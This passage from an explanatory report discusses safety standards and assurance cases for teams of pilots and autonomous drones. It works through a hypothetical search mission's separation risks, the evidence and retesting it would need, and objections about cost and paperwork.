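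CRUSER hopes to influence 882F, a successor to 882E. The Pentagon amended 882E in September 2023. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describes a plan to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write a replacement or revise an existing standard. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026), a Department of the Air Force safety supplement, still cites 882E.

Older guidance had already dropped the assumption that a person is in control. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), written for use with MIL-STD-882, uses the term "authorized entity" for whoever or whatever has immediate control of an uncrewed system, because the controller might be another machine. The term is useful, but identifying each aircraft's controller doesn't determine which aircraft must give way.

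Armed teams face an additional rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It could cover a Collaborative Combat Aircraft that carries missiles, but not an unarmed search drone. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve some systems. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through but imposed no major new limits on development.

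The directive treats failure more broadly than section 25.1309 does. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version included breakdowns in human-machine interaction and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Both occurred in the boat search.

The directive may soon be updated. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Department of War 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, three weeks before the deadline. Anyone seeking approval now should check for a newer version.

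The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People usually apply this definition to the drone or missile, but CSIS argues that the update should extend it to the software that assigns targets to a whole group of drones. This would help assessors of teams, because otherwise each drone could pass its own review while the software coordinating them received none.

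Congress may add further requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its actions, and take manual control. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. These requirements come close to covering what the team knows, but most of them depend on a working link. Nobody could have supervised A during its 40 seconds of silence, so its safety depended on arrangements made before take-off.

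In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's counterpart to MIL-STD-882E, requires contractors to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Under the American standard, a programme mainly identifies hazards, rates their risks and tracks what it does about them. A safety case must also explain why those measures are enough together, which is the explanation a team most needs.

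### An assurance case for the search team

The case below is for the invented search team with the safeguards already proposed. The display marks A's route as unconfirmed. The control software holds back dangerous orders to B and warns the pilot at second 10 if B is already on its way. The separate team monitor checks the displayed route.

The top claim is that the team keeps A and B at least 500 metres apart throughout a search. It applies to one trained pilot and these two aircraft, with no other traffic in the area. Five subclaims support it.

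| Subclaim | Evidence required | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member knows what it needs in time | Probes in a simulator show that pilots know within ten seconds that A may leave its displayed route | The list of who needs what is complete | Pilots are much busier in service than in the simulator |
| The team detects and repairs disagreements | After injected link failures, the monitor sounds by second 13 and pilots then place A correctly | The monitor's copy of A's lost-link rules is correct | An update changes A's rules but not the copy |
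| Joint actions are safe | A hazard analysis covers the combinations of actions, and a proof shows that the software holds the dangerous orders | Both aircraft fly at 40 metres per second | A strong tailwind, or a pilot who overrides the hold |
| Authority is always clear | A written rule says who must give way in each state of the links, and crews apply it correctly in a simulator | Only one person commands B | A second operator takes over B while A is silent |
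| The team degrades safely | Testers disable each link, display and monitor, alone and in pairs, and the aircraft stay apart | B's link works while A's is down | Jamming cuts both links at once |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column *defeaters*. The people making the case have to answer each one by showing that it is false or rare enough, changing the design, or recording it as a risk that a named official accepts. Jamming requires a design change. If both links fail, B will fly a stored route too, so the software should check before take-off that the two stored routes stay at least 500 metres apart at all times.

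B's path is 1,000 metres east of A's search route, so A has to fly at least 500 metres east before the aircraft can be too close. That takes 12.5 seconds at 40 metres per second, but only 10 seconds with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. The designers could base the warning on speed over the ground or forbid the mission in strong winds.

The five subclaims are not independent layers of protection, because the software's hold, its warning about B and the separate monitor all rely on a stored copy of A's lost-link route. If they share one copy and it is wrong, all three can fail together. An assessor who multiplied their separate failure rates would make the same mistake as a crew that treats two radars suffering the same interference as independent sources.

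#### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Suppose that on one mission in 2,000, the link fails while B is already heading for A's lost-link route. The warning at second 10 leaves at least 12 seconds. If B needs four seconds to turn clear, the pilot has at least eight to respond.

If 60 pilots each face this warning once in a simulator and all respond in time, the true share of late responses could still be almost 5%, as before. The evidence therefore supports a claim that a late response brings the aircraft too close on at most about one mission in 40,000 (1/2,000 × 5%).

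If the approving official wanted one in a million, no more than 0.2% of responses could be late. Showing that would take about 1,500 independent trials with no late responses. It would probably be cheaper to have the software turn B away whenever the pilot hasn't answered after eight seconds. But that would give the software authority to move B without the pilot's approval, so the entry on authority would need new evidence.

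This calculation covers only one way for the aircraft to come too close, and the figure of one mission in 2,000 is a guess until someone measures it. But the official can use the calculation to see which number to question.

### What to test again after a change

Approval applies to a particular team, and teams change. An assurance case can reduce the rework after each change by showing which evidence depends on the part that changed.

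| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of A's software | Proofs and monitor tests that use A's rules; pilots' predictions of what A will do | Comparison of A's rules with every stored copy, proofs, and link-failure tests; pilot trials if timing or behaviour changed |
| Shorter or different pilot training | Probe results and response times; crews' use of the rules on who gives way | Simulator trials with newly trained pilots |
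| A third drone | Hazard analysis, proofs, pilot workload and alarm rates | Almost everything that concerns the combined system; tests of single aircraft can usually stand |

A small software change can have large effects elsewhere. Suppose an update makes A turn after five seconds without a link instead of ten, so that it regains contact sooner. The control software still warns the pilot at second 10, but the aircraft could now come too close at about second 17. B needs four of those seven seconds, so the pilot's time to respond falls from eight seconds to three. The trials with 60 pilots no longer support the claim, although the cockpit hasn't changed. A tester who examined A alone might miss this and call the update an improvement.

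Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar for weapons. After a change, testers must rerun software tests to confirm that critical safety features still work, and they must test any new operating state. This is a good rule for the machine, but a team also needs tests of whether pilots can still predict what the machine will do.

Keeping all the assumptions in one place makes the effects of a change easier to trace. According to Neogi and colleagues, the Collins Aerospace framework kept the requirements and assumptions for both the pilot and the co-pilot in a single model. When the researchers revised who did what, the model helped them catch assumptions that now conflicted.

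New combat drones can change their software during a flight. *Compliance by Design I* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes a February 2026 test in which a YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice without landing and completed the same mission points under both. The test supports the claim that the aircraft can run either program, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike between those points, where other aircraft might be flying. Three drones that can each run either program have eight possible combinations, and eight drones have 256. Testers can't fly them all, so they would need to show that both programs obey the same limits on where a drone may go and what it does when it loses its link.

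Software that learns can change without anyone issuing a new version. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learning component may stop meeting its specification if its users have different thresholds for wanting an alert. A software co-pilot that has learned one pilot's preferences could therefore be wrong for the next. The people making the assurance case can either freeze the settings before approval, or limit what the software may learn and show that every setting within those limits is safe.

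Some important changes don't involve software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could act fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. A new order from headquarters could change what such a weapon does, so procedures need version control as well as code.

Adding drones affects the pilot as well as the airspace. Suppose each drone independently loses its link for more than ten seconds on one mission in 100. With eight drones, the pilot would face at least one such dropout on about 8% of missions, and two or more on about one mission in 370. The rate of multiple dropouts could be much higher, because dropouts are often not independent: a ridge or a jammer can cut the links to several drones together. The 60 pilots who responded in time had only one lost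 link to deal with.

### Events nobody foresaw

Neogi and colleagues state that no design process will identify every hazard in a complex system. At present, people deal with much of what the designers missed. The figures on pilots' rescues mentioned earlier, from a 2013 report by an FAA working group, give some idea of how much. Malfunctions occurred in 55% of the rescues, and no procedure existed for over 45% of those, so about 25 rescues in every 100 involved a malfunction that nobody had written instructions for.

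The figures come from conventional cockpits, which usually have two pilots, but they still show that pilots' ability to improvise has prevented accidents. If a design takes that ability away, the designers need evidence that something else will prevent such accidents.

This affects the assurance case's subclaim about degrading safely, which needs more support than tests of each foreseen failure. An outside group could invent faults that neither the designers nor the crew know about, and testers could then see whether pilots notice a problem and keep the aircraft apart. The results would show whether pilots have enough information, time and control to deal with some surprises, though not all possible ones.

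The need to improvise also affects how easily the pilot should be able to override the software's hold on orders to B. Because B carries nobody, the designers might make the override slow and deliberate, but the balance would be different for an aircraft with passengers.

Operators also need to keep collecting evidence once the team is in service. It is better to count warning signs, such as long dropouts, held orders, overrides and late responses, than to wait for aircraft to come too close, because warning signs are much more common. Confirming with 95% confidence that aircraft come too close on fewer than one mission in 40,000 would take about 120,000 missions without an incident. But if the case assumes a long dropout on one mission in 100, operators should see about ten in the first 1,000 missions. If they see 40, the assumption is wrong, and they can act before anything worse happens.

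The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Crew reports alone wouldn't be enough to fill it. After the original boat search, a busy pilot might not have thought there was anything to report, but the aircraft's logs would have shown that they came within 150 metres of each other.

Neogi and colleagues suggest introducing new kinds of teaming first in work that benefits the people it puts at risk, such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after a hurricane. This is reasonable because someone adrift at sea, for example, may gladly accept a search by an unproven drone. But disasters involve smoke, damaged radio masts and overworked crews, so success there may be weak evidence of how well the teaming would work for parcel deliveries over a city. Disaster victims are also in no position to refuse, so it would be wrong to treat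 these missions as chances to experiment freely.

### Whether a whole-team case is worth the cost

A programme manager could object that this work is too expensive. Interviewing experts, listing what each member needs to know and writing tailored tests takes what Green and colleagues call "a considerable amount of effort", and every change to the team means repeating some of it. Test organisations may also have less money for this work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational test office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would give that office more to check. Delay also carries risk. CSIS argues that Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

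The manager could add that the claims are too vague to certify. Green and colleagues say military testers don't agree on what situation awareness is, and operational testing has no single standard way to measure it. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" for years without clearly defining the phrase. Neogi and colleagues concede that nobody can write good standards before the underlying research is done. Two competent officials could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same case, which would be unfair to the applicant and wouldn't make people under the flight path any safer.

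The complaint about vagueness is the easier one to answer. An applicant can replace a vague claim such as "the pilot knows what A is doing" with "the pilot knows within ten seconds that A may have left its route", which testers can mark right or wrong. Regulators also already certify equipment against words like "predictable" and "appropriate to the task". They can do this because applicants and officials agree on what those words mean for a particular aircraft, and they could do the same for a team.

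The cost is limited because the case needs to cover only interactions that could lead to a loss, and the people making it can reuse the existing evidence for each aircraft, radio and display. Some of the most valuable checks are also quick. In the boat search, an engineer could have found the hazard in an afternoon by reading two specifications side by side and asking what happens between second 10 and second 60. CSIS wants the military to learn by gaining experience in exercises, which also supports good testing. Exercises that record the pilots' and the machines' picture of the situation would produce much of the evidence a case needs.

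A more troubling objection is that a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. The review also criticised the company that was supposed to check their work independently. A case for a human-autonomy team could fail in the same way, especially if its sponsors are in a hurry and the demonstrations have gone well.

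The best protection is probably to pay a reviewer to find defeaters in the assurance case, with access to the logs and software. This is more useful than having someone confirm that every section is complete. Access could be a problem for military drones. The Lieber Institute lists the difficulty of validating proprietary algorithms, and possible limits on transparency, among the obstacles to legal review. It is best to secure access before signing the contract, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

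The cost objection is hardest to answer for teams that form during a mission. The US services want to hand drones to one another in flight, and nobody could prepare a separate assurance case for every mix of pilots, aircraft and software versions. An official could instead approve a set of conditions for joining. A drone might have to carry a current lost-link route, share it with every aircraft nearby and accept the team's rule on which aircraft gives way. The case would then cover any team whose members meet the conditions, up to the largest size tested. A drone that couldn't meet them would have to stay out of the team's airspace, even when it could help the pilot.
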